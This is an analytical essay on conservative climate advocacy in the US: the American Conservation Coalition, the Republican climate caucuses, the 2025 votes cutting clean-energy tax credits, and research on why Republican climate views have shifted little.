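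The coalition also left out the endangerment finding, which the EPA was already trying to scrap. Trump announced the repeal in February 2026 (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). The coalition does not appear to have taken a prominent public position on the repeal, but this is not evidence that it approved. It dislikes "top-down mandates" but also wants lower emissions, and the repeal put those two aims in conflict. Open criticism would have shown that the coalition was willing to risk its access over climate, but it might also have ended that access.

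### Lower emissions without agreement on climate

Franz disagrees with people who think her group has given up too much. She said in Grist that a person doesn't need to be "bought into a progressive climate agenda to reduce emissions." Barnard said it is still a win if Republicans pass a bill to boost nuclear and clean energy for the sake of the economy or national security.

Motives don't affect emissions. A nuclear plant that replaces a coal plant cuts the same amount of carbon dioxide whether its supporters were worried about warming or about China. Backer points out that Iowa put up wind turbines because the state is windy, without a sweeping federal mandate. The coalition also credits cheap natural gas from shale with cutting American emissions.

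Someone who supports energy projects for jobs or security has no particular reason to prefer low-carbon ones. One example is the permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of the federal permitting process in decades. Green found that the coalition and its political arm spent $300,000 lobbying for this bill and one other.

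*Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reports that both clean-energy and fossil fuel advocates supported the law, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. The letter *132 Organizations Oppose the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (America the Beautiful for All, 2026) urged Congress to remove the most controversial parts or vote the bill down, because it would give the Trump administration more power to pursue a "deregulatory, pro-industry" agenda. Supporters also disagree about what the law is for. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the two Senate Democrats who wrote it, wants it to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has been reluctant to support. *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (White House, 2026) promotes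 it as a way to get faster permits, lower costs and more jobs.

A coal plant releases roughly one ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, and a modern gas plant about 0.4 tons. If the law helps a wind farm replace coal power, each megawatt-hour saves about a ton. But if it also helps a gas plant supply a new data center, every 2.5 megawatt-hours from that plant would cancel the saving from one megawatt-hour of wind. Whether the law proves Franz right therefore depends on what companies build under it, which will take years to find out.

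### Influence or adaptation

Matthew Burgess, an environmental economist at the University of Wyoming, is the coalition's most useful defender, because he studies how to make climate less partisan and has compared the coalition with its rivals. He told Grist that Republicans had moved away from outright denial in recent years, and that the coalition was probably the most important advocacy group behind "whatever movement there's been on the Republican side." He told Cama that republicEn and Citizens' Climate Lobby, which want a carbon price, lack the coalition's credibility within the party. He noted that Burgum, Wright and Zeldin do not deny climate change or humans' role in it.

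Some of the coalition's other admirers have had formal ties to it. Heather Reams, who praised its work to Cama, sits on its board. Eli Lehrer of the R Street Institute, who told Grist that the coalition has an impact in Washington because it has an impact around the country, was on its advisory board in 2020.

Burgess qualified his claim with the phrase "whatever movement there's been", and his evidence concerns what politicians are willing to say. Among Republican voters, Gallup has found that belief in human-caused climate change has fallen since 2017, the year the coalition began. Even if the coalition helped end denial among leading Republicans, the three officials Burgess mentioned still went on to weaken climate policy while accepting that climate change is real.

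Critics on the left think the coalition's incremental approach slows bolder action. Some of its statements do make the administration's policies easier to defend. In early 2025, Franz told Cama she was "cautiously optimistic" that Trump's cuts to the National Park Service and the Forest Service would benefit those agencies. Green reports that the coalition has also publicly supported data centers in the past year. It did so, according to Green, with funding from companies that stand to gain from them, including Amazon, the AI company Anthropic, ExxonMobil and the oil producer Continental Resources. The coalition's spokeswoman replied that permitting reform should not mean "a negation of all environmental standards". The coalition has also urged data centers to invest in clean power.

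Critics on the right worry about different donors. InfluenceWatch calls the coalition "nominally right-leaning" and points to a $10,000 grant in 2018 from the National Audubon Society, which would also receive the coalition's assets if the coalition dissolved. That grant was less than 5% of the coalition's revenue for the year. A larger grant, $100,000 over two years from the liberal Hewlett Foundation, supplied about a third of the contributions to the coalition's campus affiliate in 2018. The coalition still came out against Curbelo's carbon tax that year, so if liberal donors were trying to buy its support for one, they didn't get it.

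The corporate donations are harder to judge. The coalition supported faster permits before its recent work on data centers, so the donors may have paid for a position it already held. Its support for data centers is newer, so the timing of the donations matters more. Minutes or emails showing when its leaders settled on that position and when the companies first gave money would help determine whether the donations influenced it.

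The best evidence of influence would come from issues on which the coalition or Backer disagreed with leading Republicans.

| Issue | The coalition or Backer | Leading Republicans | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | For | For | Trump supports it |
| Faster permits | For | For | Trump signed a law |
| Clean-energy tax credits | Keep them | Cut most of them | Congress cut most of them |
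| Coal leasing on federal land | Backer objected to its priority over nature | For | Burgum opened 13.1 million acres |
| Sale of federal land | Backer opposed it | Divided | Lee gave up the plan |

On this short list, the coalition got what it wanted when Republicans agreed with it or were divided, and lost when the leadership opposed it. That looks more like adapting to the party than influencing it. But a group can have influence by moving an issue up the agenda or supplying the details of a bill, even when everyone already agrees with the general aim. Drafts of the permitting bill that took wording from the coalition's proposals would be good evidence of such influence, as would senators' accounts of what they changed after meeting its staff.

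It would also help to compare Republican legislators whose districts get a coalition chapter with those whose districts don't, provided the comparison starts before the chapters open. The coalition probably recruits most easily where Republicans are already sympathetic, which would make a comparison done only afterward misleading. Suppose support for nuclear subsidies rises from 50% to 58% among legislators whose districts get a chapter, and from 30% to 36% among the rest. The first group ends up 22 points ahead, but it started 20 points ahead, so the chapters could account for only two points of the gap.

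It could avoid that problem by choosing at random which congressional offices its members visit first, then checking which legislators co-sponsor its bills. But Congress has only about 270 Republicans. With half of them in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 17 percentage points, and few lobbying visits are likely to have an effect that large. Randomly choosing which campuses get new chapters first would allow a larger test, but it would measure the effect on students, not on Congress.

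## Republican climate caucuses and the votes of 2025

Republican legislators may listen more readily to each other than to a lobby group, because their colleagues work under the same party leaders and worry about the same primary voters. John Curtis relied on this when he started the Conservative Climate Caucus in 2021, as a Utah congressman. The caucus is a voluntary group of legislators with no formal power over bills, as is the older Climate Solutions Caucus, which also admits Democrats. Both faced their clearest test in 2025, when Republicans set out to cut the clean-energy tax credits that Democrats had passed in 2022.

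### What members had to do to join

Two Florida congressmen, Republican Carlos Curbelo and Democrat Ted Deutch, founded the Climate Solutions Caucus in February 2016 with help from Citizens' Climate Lobby. Members had to join in pairs, one from each party. The rule kept the caucus balanced but set no standard for beliefs or votes, and it gave Democrats who wanted to join a reason to welcome almost any Republican. Sierra Club's *A Bipartisan Caucus Aims to Propel Congress Forward on Climate Change* describes two surprising recruits: Darrell Issa, who had received a mock award for climate denial from environmental campaigners, and Matt Gaetz, who had introduced a bill to abolish the EPA.

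In BloombergQuint's *These Republican Climate Hawks Get Low Environmental Marks* (2018), the Democratic activist RL Miller called the Republican members "climate peacocks" who showed off their feathers but did nothing. Citizens' Climate Lobby replied that it was too early to judge them.

About a third of the House caucus's sitting Republicans lost their seats in November 2018, including Curbelo, who had introduced a carbon tax bill that summer. He lost narrowly to a Democrat, not in a primary as Bob Inglis had, so his defeat isn't evidence that Republican voters punished him for the tax. It does suggest that a Republican can't count on climate-minded voters to save him in a bad year for his party. The caucus then went quiet until Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan relaunched it in 2023.

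Curtis admitted only Republicans to the Conservative Climate Caucus. The Salt Lake Tribune's *What the new Conservative Climate Caucus believes* (2021) reported that 52 joined at the launch, about a quarter of the party's House members. They signed a list of beliefs that did not commit them to a target, a bill or a vote. The first was that the climate is changing and that decades of global industry have "contributed to that change". The rest were easier for Republicans to accept. Fossil fuels could be "a major part of the global solution", and according to the caucus's *What We Believe*, China was the greatest immediate obstacle to cutting world emissions.

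Curtis wanted colleagues to become comfortable with the subject before he asked them for anything. He told The Christian Science Monitor that many conservatives tense up at the word "climate" because they associate it with Al Gore and the Green New Deal. Asking little of members helped him recruit, and by May 2024 the caucus had 82 members, including the chairs of the House committees on energy, natural resources and science. But because joining required so little, membership revealed little about how someone would vote.

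In January 2025 Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, who had succeeded Curtis as chair, said the caucus would do more advocacy. Brugger (2025), in *GOP climate caucus has a new mission*, asked whether she would oppose a budget bill that repealed the subsidies she cared about. "Have I drawn a red line yet? No," she said. Buddy Carter of Georgia, a vice chair with a $7.6 billion electric vehicle and battery plant in his district, said party leaders had told members not to take positions they could not back away from.

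### The letters and the votes

Eighteen House Republicans had already asked Speaker Mike Johnson in August 2024 not to scrap the credits without scrutiny. The main series of letters began the following spring, when House Republicans (2025) wrote on March 9 to Jason Smith, chair of the tax-writing committee. Garbarino was the first of 21 signers, who also included Miller-Meeks, Carter, Jen Kiggans of Virginia, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Don Bacon of Nebraska, Mike Lawler of New York and David Valadao of California. They asked for "targeted and pragmatic" changes and warned that ending credits early would raise electricity bills. They did not mention climate change or emissions.

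Four Senate Republicans made much the same case a month later to their majority leader, John Thune (Senate Republicans, 2025). The signers were Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Curtis, who was by then a senator.

On May 14, after Smith's committee published its draft, 14 of the 21 House signers responded in *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform* (Office of Rep. Jen Kiggans, 2025). They praised the draft's gradual phase-outs and asked for three technical changes. Republican leaders instead made the bill harsher to win over conservatives who wanted full repeal. The House passed it on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

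In June a group of House Republicans (2025) asked the Senate to fix the bill. NOTUS's *Moderate Republicans Are ‘Deeply Concerned’ About Provisions in the Reconciliation Bill* reported that the 13 signers had just supported the bill they were objecting to. The Senate passed its version on July 1, when Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie, and the House approved that version on July 3 by 218 to 214.

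| Appeal | Signers | Voted no in the House in May | Voted no on the final law in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| House letter, March | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Senate letter, April | 4 | not applicable | 1 (Tillis) |
| House statement, May | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| House letter, June | 13 | 0 | 1 (Brian Fitzpatrick) |

Garbarino missed the May vote because, according to Johnson, he had fallen asleep. Garbarino had intended to vote yes, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*.

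No one on the Conservative Climate Caucus's roster voted against the bill in either House vote. The two Republicans who voted no in May, Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson, wanted deeper spending cuts. Massie voted no again in July, as did Fitzpatrick. Fitzpatrick has belonged to the bipartisan caucus and still sponsors a carbon tax, but he and Tillis objected mainly to cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Tillis had also announced two days before the final Senate vote that he would not run again. None of the Republicans who signed the letters appears to have opposed the law mainly because of the energy credits.

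Any one of the House signers who voted yes in May could have defeated the bill, 215 to 214, by voting no. Curtis, Murkowski or Moran could have done the same in the Senate. In the July House vote, two members would have had to switch, because a tied vote fails. Leaders might have found a replacement vote or won one back with a concession, but a concession was what the signers wanted.

### Why the other side's threats worked

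A few votes were enough to win deeper cuts to the energy credits. Four conservatives, Chip Roy of Texas, Ralph Norman of South Carolina, Andrew Clyde of Georgia and Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma, blocked the bill in the House Budget Committee on a Friday in May by voting against it. According to Utility Dive, they let it through that Sunday night after negotiating the cuts, then kept asking for more. They won further cuts before the bill reached the floor. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Roy still complained that the rollback was too soft, but he voted for the final law.

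Siegel and Bikales (2025), in *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits*, described the March letter as a similar warning that its signers might oppose the budget bill. Two days later, Carter considerably weakened that warning. "For me, it's not a red line," he said in *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*, also by Brugger.

A threat to vote no works only if leaders believe the legislator would accept the failure of the whole bill. Roy and his allies plausibly would have, but most of the signers would have lost things they wanted more than the credits. The Hill's *House moderates accept sledgehammer approach to green energy tax credits* reported that Lawler called a bigger deduction for state and local taxes his "number one focus in Washington", and that Young Kim of California also gave it as a reason to support the bill. These members had bargaining power,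 but they used it on taxes. The credits had low salience even for legislators who sincerely supported them, because they ranked the credits below something else.

Local jobs did not change the ranking. Carter's district had seven projects linked to the 2022 law, with 4,462 jobs, according to Inside Climate News. Norman's had six, with 1,933 jobs. He was one of 38 House Republicans who had signed a rival letter calling for full repeal. Twenty-eight of the 38 represented districts at least ten points more Republican than the country, where a primary challenger is a greater danger than a Democrat.

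A 2023 House vote on whether to reverse President Biden's pause on new solar tariffs suggests when local interests can matter. Nathan Mariano analysed the vote in *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Eight of 217 Republicans and 12 of 206 Democrats broke with their parties. With each additional solar factory in their district, representatives were more than twice as likely to support the tariffs, but this mostly explained the Democratic defections. Republicans could defect without appearing to side with clean energy against fossil fuels, because solar manufacturers wanted the tariffs and many solar installers did not. Defecting also didn't put the president's whole agenda at risk, as it would have in 2025.

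### What the final law kept

The signers may have had more influence on the law's details than on the vote. Their June letter made three requests, and the final law met each at least in part.

| Request | House bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Base wind and solar deadlines on when construction starts | Start within 60 days and produce power by the end of 2028 | Start by July 4, 2026, or produce power by the end of 2027 |
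| Relax the rules on Chinese parts and materials | Near-total ban for projects started after 2025 | Limits that tighten each year |
| Let companies keep selling their credits | Restricted | Allowed, except to certain foreign buyers |

The right to sell credits matters because a new developer often owes little tax. A developer that earns a $10 million credit but owes $1 million in tax can use only a tenth of the credit that year. Selling the credit to a profitable company gives the developer most of its value in cash at once. The new construction deadline was also valuable, because a wind or solar developer that started building in time usually had about four more years to finish.

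Earlier, Smith's draft had kept the credit for biofuels, one of Miller-Meeks's priorities, and House leaders had given nuclear plants easier deadlines than wind and solar. Under the final law, new nuclear, geothermal and battery projects can get the full credit if they start construction by the end of 2033. The law also kept credits for carbon capture. But Republicans who had never joined a climate caucus also liked nuclear power and biofuels, so these provisions are weak evidence that the caucuses had influence.

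The changes for wind and solar are better evidence, because President Trump wanted their tax credits gone. Murkowski and Iowa's two Republican senators, Joni Ernst and Chuck Grassley, proposed an amendment to give wind and solar projects more time and to remove a new tax on them. The Senate's final text did both. Rhodium Group's *Senate Reconciliation Bill Keeps Cuts to Clean Energy* called the removal of the tax the most notable change, but concluded that the Senate had largely kept the House's cuts. Mariano thought the result was close to full repeal for wind and solar. Murkowski voted for the bill, then told reporters it was "not good enough", according to Evergreen Action, a climate campaign group.

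The signers lost most of what they had asked to keep from the 2022 law, but a good deal survived that would have ended under the full repeal 38 of their colleagues wanted. In their June letter, they said they were "proud" to have helped prevent full repeal. How much they achieved depends on what would have happened without them, which is impossible to tell from the final text because the House letters, the four senators and millions of dollars of outside lobbying all pushed in the same direction. Murkowski has the strongest claim to credit, because the Senate adopted changes she had requested in writing and would have struggled to pass the bill without her vote.

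Curtis did use his power after the law passed. Trump ordered the Treasury to tighten its definition of starting construction, which could have taken back much of the extra time. Curtis and Grassley responded by delaying the confirmation of Treasury nominees. The August rules were stricter than the old ones but less severe than many developers had feared. Delaying a few nominees was much less risky than voting against the president's main bill, which may be why Curtis was willing to do it.

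### The repeal of the endangerment finding

Lee Zeldin, whose EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, had belonged to the Conservative Climate Caucus when he was in the House.

The repeal "barely registered" among Republicans in Congress, according to E&E News' *Republicans unmoved by endangerment finding repeal*. On the day Trump announced it, Curtis and Murkowski stayed quiet or avoided questions. When the EPA proposed the repeal in July 2025, Curtis had declined to comment and Murkowski had called the move "not unexpected", according to E&E News' *Democrats vow to fight Trump climate action rollback*. Tillis objected, arguing that businesses suffer when each new president reverses the last one's rules. The EPA published a collection of praise from other Republicans, including Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who said she was "thrilled".

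The caucus's list of beliefs accepted that industry had contributed to warming but did not call for regulation, so a member could support the repeal without contradicting it. Curtis, the caucus's founder, had hoped to make Republicans comfortable talking about climate change, but he chose not to discuss the repeal, the largest change in federal climate policy for years.

### How caucus members score

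The League of Conservation Voters (LCV) scores every member of Congress on environmental votes. It is an interested party, since it campaigns in elections and, by 2024, had not endorsed a Republican for four years. LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard 2025* calls the budget law the "Big Ugly Bill", counts it twice and also covers issues such as worker protection and democracy. Republicans get no credit for caucus meetings or helpful changes to a draft. The scores are still useful for comparing Republicans with one another, because the same votes count for all of them.

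Inside Climate News' *These Republicans Claim Climate Caucus Credentials, but Their Votes Tell Another Story* reports that Republicans in the Climate Solutions Caucus averaged 16% on the League's scorecard released in early 2018. For 2023, *Vulnerable House Republicans flock to climate caucus* (Cama, 2024) gives an average of 5% for the Conservative Climate Caucus and 4% for all House Republicans, which implies about 3.4% for Republicans outside the caucus. The League's averages are rounded, so the true gap between members and non-members could be anywhere from almost nothing to about three points.

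The letter signers stand out more. About 170 of some 220 House Republicans scored zero in 2025, but only six of the 21 March signers did: Carter, Ciscomani, Mark Amodei, Vince Fong, Erin Houchin and John James. The other 15 signers cast at least one vote the League approved of, as did about one in six of the House Republicans who didn't sign. The signers' scores were still very low. Garbarino got 9%, or about three approved votes out of 32. In the Senate, Moran scored zero. Utah's two senators averaged 3%, and Mike Lee, who had tried to sell federal land, scored 3%, so Curtis did no better than Lee.

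None of this shows that joining a caucus or signing a letter changed anyone's votes. Curbelo told Cama that there is "a self-selection process", because Republicans who can win a closely divided district tend to be more moderate anyway. As with the American Conservation Coalition's chapters, a fair comparison would need data from before members joined.

### A cheap signal or a useful bloc

Craig Auster of the League told Cama that members used the caucus as "cover" for votes that helped the oil and gas industry. Some members' remarks support him. Miller-Meeks acknowledged that belonging could help with re-election, though she doubted that was why people joined. In 2024, seven of the nine House Republicans in the closest races were members. But only 12 of the 82 members represented districts that Biden had won in 2020, so most had little need to impress swing voters. The simplest explanation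 for why those members joined is that they had almost nothing to lose by it.

Members who went further did face some risk. In 2024 Curtis proposed a study of the emissions from making industrial goods, and oil refiners targeted House Republicans who considered supporting it. Supporting even a study was riskier than joining the caucus, and so a stronger sign of commitment. Miller-Meeks, the caucus's next chair, did not back the bill.

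Defenders can point to work that the League's scores miss. Cama reported that in 2023 Curtis and the caucus helped defeat amendments that would have gutted energy efficiency and infrastructure programs. In 2025 a few legislators knew the tax credits well enough to ask for precise changes, and the Senate made some of them. Andrew Mills, of the American Conservation Coalition's political arm, told The Hill that the House signers were "pragmatic individuals" who knew they had to get something done.

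It is less clear that they needed a caucus for this. Even if every March signer belonged to the Conservative Climate Caucus, about three-quarters of its 80 members did not sign. The evidence fits a smaller group of perhaps 20 House Republicans who would ask for changes to a bill but not risk defeating it. The caucus may have helped them find each other and learn the subject. Records of how they organised the letters would show whether it did.

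That smaller group is also vulnerable in elections. Just before the November 2026 elections, Davidson and Cama (2026), in *Conservative climate movement faces a blue wave wipeout*, reported that the caucus was down to 66 members. Fifteen of them were retiring, had lost primaries or were seeking other offices, and 11 more were in tight races. Nine of the 21 March signers were also in tight races. Miller-Meeks lost in a year when tariffs and the Iran war had hurt Republicans in Iowa, according to CBS News' *Democrat Christina Bohannan unseats Iowa GOP Rep. Mariannette Miller-Meeks in third matchup* (2026).

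Curtis told the Deseret News (*Conservative climate group faces a midterm reckoning*, 2026) that the Republicans most likely to talk about climate happen to hold vulnerable seats. He expected to find replacements, because new members are more open to the subject than colleagues who have spent years calling it a hoax. But if the most willing recruits keep coming from districts that Republicans lose in bad years, few will stay long enough to gain the seniority that makes other legislators listen.

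## Explanations for the small movement in Republican positions

According to Gallup, Republican voters have become less likely to attribute global warming to human activity since 2017, when two of the main eco-right groups began. In 2025, almost all the congressional Republicans who had asked to keep the clean-energy tax credits voted for the law that cut them. These two setbacks may have different causes. Voters do not have to win primaries or please donors, and few of them read bills, so an explanation that is right about legislators can have little to do with voters.

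### Cues from party leaders and the news

Republicans may take their views on climate mainly from party leaders and conservative media, which reach them far more often than any eco-right group does. If so, opinion should shift when leaders change their message, especially among people who follow the news closely.

The Green New Deal gave researchers a chance to watch for this. In December 2018, when few voters had heard of the plan, 57% of conservative Republicans supported it in a poll, according to *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue* (McConnell, 2022). Over the next four months, Democrats introduced it in Congress, and Republican politicians and Fox News attacked it. By April, support among conservative Republicans had fallen to 32%, Gizmodo reported. *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) compared the December and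 April surveys. It found that Democrats still supported the plan but support among Republicans had fallen sharply, and that the Republicans who had heard most about it liked it least.

The fall was especially steep among regular viewers of Fox News. Grist reported that support among Republicans who watched it more than once a week dropped from 54% to 22%. In April, 56% of those who watched less often supported the plan, according to Axios' *The state of the Green New Deal* (2019). Support had probably fallen among them too. In December, 64% of all Republicans were in favor. If half of all Republicans were regular viewers, support among the rest would have been about 74% in December and fallen by 18 points, compared with 32 among regular viewers.

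Party cues may not explain all of this, because people were also learning what was in the plan. The resolution that Democrats introduced in February called for living-wage jobs, stronger collective bargaining and more money for higher education. A Republican who liked a pollster's short description of the plan could have turned against it after learning about these proposals, regardless of who wrote them.

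McConnell dealt with this problem by keeping the policy's contents the same. In early 2021 she asked 1,203 people in the rural West to rate, from 1 to 7, a policy that would reduce greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure. Some read the same description with the name "the Green New Deal" attached. The name lowered the average rating by 0.64 points overall and by 0.93 among Republicans, while the fall among Democrats was small enough to be chance. McConnell gives the overall effect as 9.1 percentage points, which is 0.64 divided by seven rather than a fall in the share of people who supported the policy. Telling people first about drought, wildfires and heatwaves in the West did little to offset the drop in ratings.

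Most of the disagreement appeared even without the policy's name. Democrats rated the unnamed policy 6.2 and Republicans rated it 3.2, a gap of 3.0 points. With the name, the gap was 3.6 points, so the name accounts for about a sixth of that gap. But the description may already have sounded Democratic to some Republicans, in which case the experiment understates the effect of party.

Longer records also connect Republican doubt to political news. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether conservatives doubted global warming, but had no influence on whether they rejected evolution. Politicians argue about climate far more than about evolution, so this difference is to be expected if their arguments caused the doubt. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate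 as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, similarly found that people divide by party over warming only as they learn about the issue and what leaders say about it.

Republicans may also react against Democrats. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 polls with an automated analysis of news coverage. It found that changes in climate scepticism, including among Republicans, tracked what party leaders said, especially Democratic leaders. Democrats tend to talk about climate when a bill is pending, which is also when its opponents campaign hardest, so the polls alone cannot establish the cause. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment with 3,000 people, which they present as further evidence that cues from the other party matter.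 A conservative messenger can do little about those cues, because his audience will still hear Democrats talking about climate.

Researchers have repeatedly studied whether Donald Trump's doubts about warming made Republicans more sceptical, most recently in *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025). *Emotional foundations of the public climate change divide* used longitudinal data from the 2016 election and found that belief in climate change fell immediately after he won. It is less clear that the effect lasted, since Gallup's later figures show a decline in Republican belief and Pew's do not. Trump cannot have caused the 35-point gap that already existed in 2008.

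Trump did make the eco-right's work harder. Waldman (2020), in *‘It’s a setback.’ Trump’s climate denials worry Republicans*, reported that the party had spent several years moving away from denial when Trump undercut the effort in a single week. Grist's *Despite Trump, more Republicans grasp that climate change is our fault* is more hopeful, reporting that Republican opinion drifts back toward the scientific consensus when the party's leaders talk less about climate. Persuading a hostile leader to drop the subject might therefore help as much as finding a friendly speaker.

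Belief in climate change also fell among Democrats after 2008, which cues from leaders do not explain. The recession is a plausible reason. *Cost Sensitivity, Partisan Cues, and Support for the Green New Deal* (Benegal and Green, 2022) cites studies that found agreement with climate science declined during recessions, across party lines and in several countries.

### Whether a dissenter loses his audience

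Conservatives may stop seeing a fellow conservative as one of their own if he asks for a carbon tax. The speakers who asked for the most would then lose the listeners they most need, and only those who asked for little would keep their standing.

The history of the eco-right seems to fit the idea that listeners hold dissent against the person who voices it. Inglis lost his seat after proposing a carbon tax, while the American Conservation Coalition dropped the idea of a tax and later befriended cabinet secretaries. But Inglis had also voted for the bank bailout, and the secretaries may have liked the coalition's views on nuclear power as much as its silence on taxes. Both histories would therefore look much the same even if listeners did not hold dissent against anyone.

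*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) reports nine survey experiments on subjects that included climate change and the rise of China. On some issues, experts could shift opinion even when the other side had endorsed them, while on others only messages with a party's name attached made any difference. Guisinger and Saunders expected party to matter most where the parties are furthest apart. If that holds for climate, a Republican speaker loses his main advantage when his audience stops seeing him as a Republican.

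Experiments on trusted speakers only partly support this explanation. *Counteracting climate denial*, a systematic review, describes research in which military speakers raised conservatives' belief in climate change and their concern about it, but not their support for policies to limit it. Perhaps audiences trusted the speakers to describe a threat but not to choose policies. The speakers had not lost their standing, though, since people still believed them about the threat.

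A direct test would be to survey Republicans on how much they trust a familiar politician or radio host, then survey the same people again after he has endorsed a carbon tax and other conservatives have attacked him for it. Asking both times about a second speaker who endorsed nothing would show how much trust changes anyway.

### Dislike of the remedy

Climate policy has usually meant taxes or regulations, and many conservatives dislike both. They might accept that warming is a problem and still oppose these policies. Solution aversion is the stronger claim that disliking the policies makes people doubt the problem.

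There is good evidence that many Republicans dislike climate policies. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Climate Change and Policies to Address the Issue* (2024), 56% of Republicans said that such policies usually hurt the economy, while 52% of Democrats said they usually help. Cost also puts off voters more generally. *Public Opinion Foundations of the Clean Energy Transition* (Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley, 2023) describes an experiment in four countries in which doubling the cost of a global climate agreement, from 1% to 2% of national income, cut support by 20 points. It also cites research estimating that American households are willing to pay about $80 a year to cut emissions. That implies a carbon price of only $2 to $8 a ton, whereas the Climate Leadership Council wanted to start at $40.

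The Council would have returned the money as rebates. Gazmararian and colleagues note that rebates raise support in surveys, but that even a simple partisan argument can erase the gain.

Benegal and Green found much less sensitivity to cost. In the spring of 2019 they asked 2,008 Americans about six climate policies, each randomly shown with no price or with a low, medium or high one. Four of the policies carried a Democratic endorsement and two a Republican one, including a carbon dividend based on the Council's plan. The price made little difference to support for most of the policies. Support for the carbon dividend was 41% with no price attached and between 43% and 47% with one, perhaps because respondents were told that polluters would pay.

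The two sets of findings can be reconciled because the studies presented costs differently. Participants in the four-country experiment were told what an agreement would cost their household each month, which anyone can compare with a heating bill. Benegal and Green gave total costs for whole programs, and few people have an intuitive sense of sums that large. A Republican campaigning against a carbon tax would talk about the price of gasoline, so the household figures are probably the better guide to how voters would react.

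Benegal and Green also conclude that party matters more than cost, but their evidence for this is weaker because they randomized the prices and not the endorsements. Republicans may have preferred the Republican policies because a Republican had proposed them, or because one was a plan for nuclear power and carbon capture that they would have liked whoever proposed it.

The best-known evidence for solution aversion comes from the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, who in 2014 gave people a scientific forecast of warming together with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. No climate message in the recent megastudies produced nearly as large a difference. Some of the gap may reflect what people were willing to say, since Republicans who had just read a case for regulation could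 show their disapproval by rejecting the science that came with it.

Solution aversion also fits the history poorly. In 1997 governments were negotiating binding emissions limits for the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, yet Republicans were as likely as Democrats to say that the effects of warming had begun. By 2022 the main federal remedy was subsidies, and eco-right groups were talking about nuclear power and innovation, but Republican belief had fallen. Conservatives in other countries dislike taxes too, but Tesler found that the United States was the only country where interest in politics predicted both conservatives' doubt and liberals' belief. This suggests that American political debate explains much of the divide.

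### Primaries, donors and pledges

Campaign groups can punish a legislator regardless of what most of his voters think. In 2008, Americans for Prosperity, founded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, began asking candidates to pledge to oppose any climate legislation that raised net government revenue. A signer who later changed his mind would give a primary challenger an easy line of attack.

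The pledge allowed a carbon tax if other taxes were cut by the same amount, as Inglis proposed, but hardly any Republicans supported his plan. Either something other than the pledge stopped them, or they doubted that voters would see the difference between his plan and one that raised taxes overall. The candidates who signed were probably also those who disliked climate bills most, so their votes would be weak evidence of the pledge's effect.

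If pressure from donors and activists is the main obstacle, Republican legislators should be more hostile to climate action than Republican voters. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* found a similar gap in belief in eight countries, with right-leaning politicians less likely than right-leaning citizens to believe that people are changing the climate. But these politicians appear to doubt the science themselves, which doesn't fit the idea that they vote against their own judgment to please donors. Primaries and donors may still have helped decide which politicians got elected.

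Interest groups also try to influence what legislators think voters want. Gazmararian and colleagues argue that these groups spend heavily on this and that it contributes to inaction. Voters also misjudge one another. According to *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026), Republicans and regular Fox News viewers underestimate public support for climate policies by 25 to 40 points. Every other group in the data was off by more than 20 points on average, so conservative media cannot be the only cause. Republicans who think they are alone in wanting a climate policy have little reason to tell their representatives about it.

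Retiring legislators provide a rough test of whether fear of a primary explains Republican positions, because they no longer face one. Two of the four Republicans who sponsored a carbon fee in 2018 were leaving Congress, as was Thom Tillis when he voted against the 2025 budget law. But when the House condemned carbon taxes in March 2024, the only Republican to vote no was Brian Fitzpatrick, who was staying, although several others had already announced their retirement. Some of those retiring may have wanted jobs that required the party's goodwill, but the simpler reading is that most of them sincerely opposed carbon taxes.

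Conservative Republicans are also more likely to favor a candidate who opposes climate action than one who supports it. When a group attacks a legislator for supporting a carbon tax, it is therefore often telling primary voters about something they would hold against him anyway.

### Low salience

Republican voters may care too little about climate to make a politician act on it. *About half of Americans view climate and energy policy as very important*, a 2025 survey by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, found that 28% of Republicans called climate policy very important, while 65% said the same of immigration. Among Democrats, 69% called climate policy very important.

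That 28% is well above the 8% of Republicans who told Leiserowitz and colleagues that global warming would be very important to their vote for Congress. The lower figure matters more to legislators, because people can call many policies important but can cast only one vote in a race, and other issues compete for it.

Low salience explains why Republicans who acted on climate got so little credit for it, but not why Republicans voted almost unanimously against carbon taxes. If voters barely cared, legislators should have been free to vote either way, and one would expect their votes to be more divided. Something else must have pushed them, such as their own beliefs, party leaders or the minority of voters who were strongly opposed.

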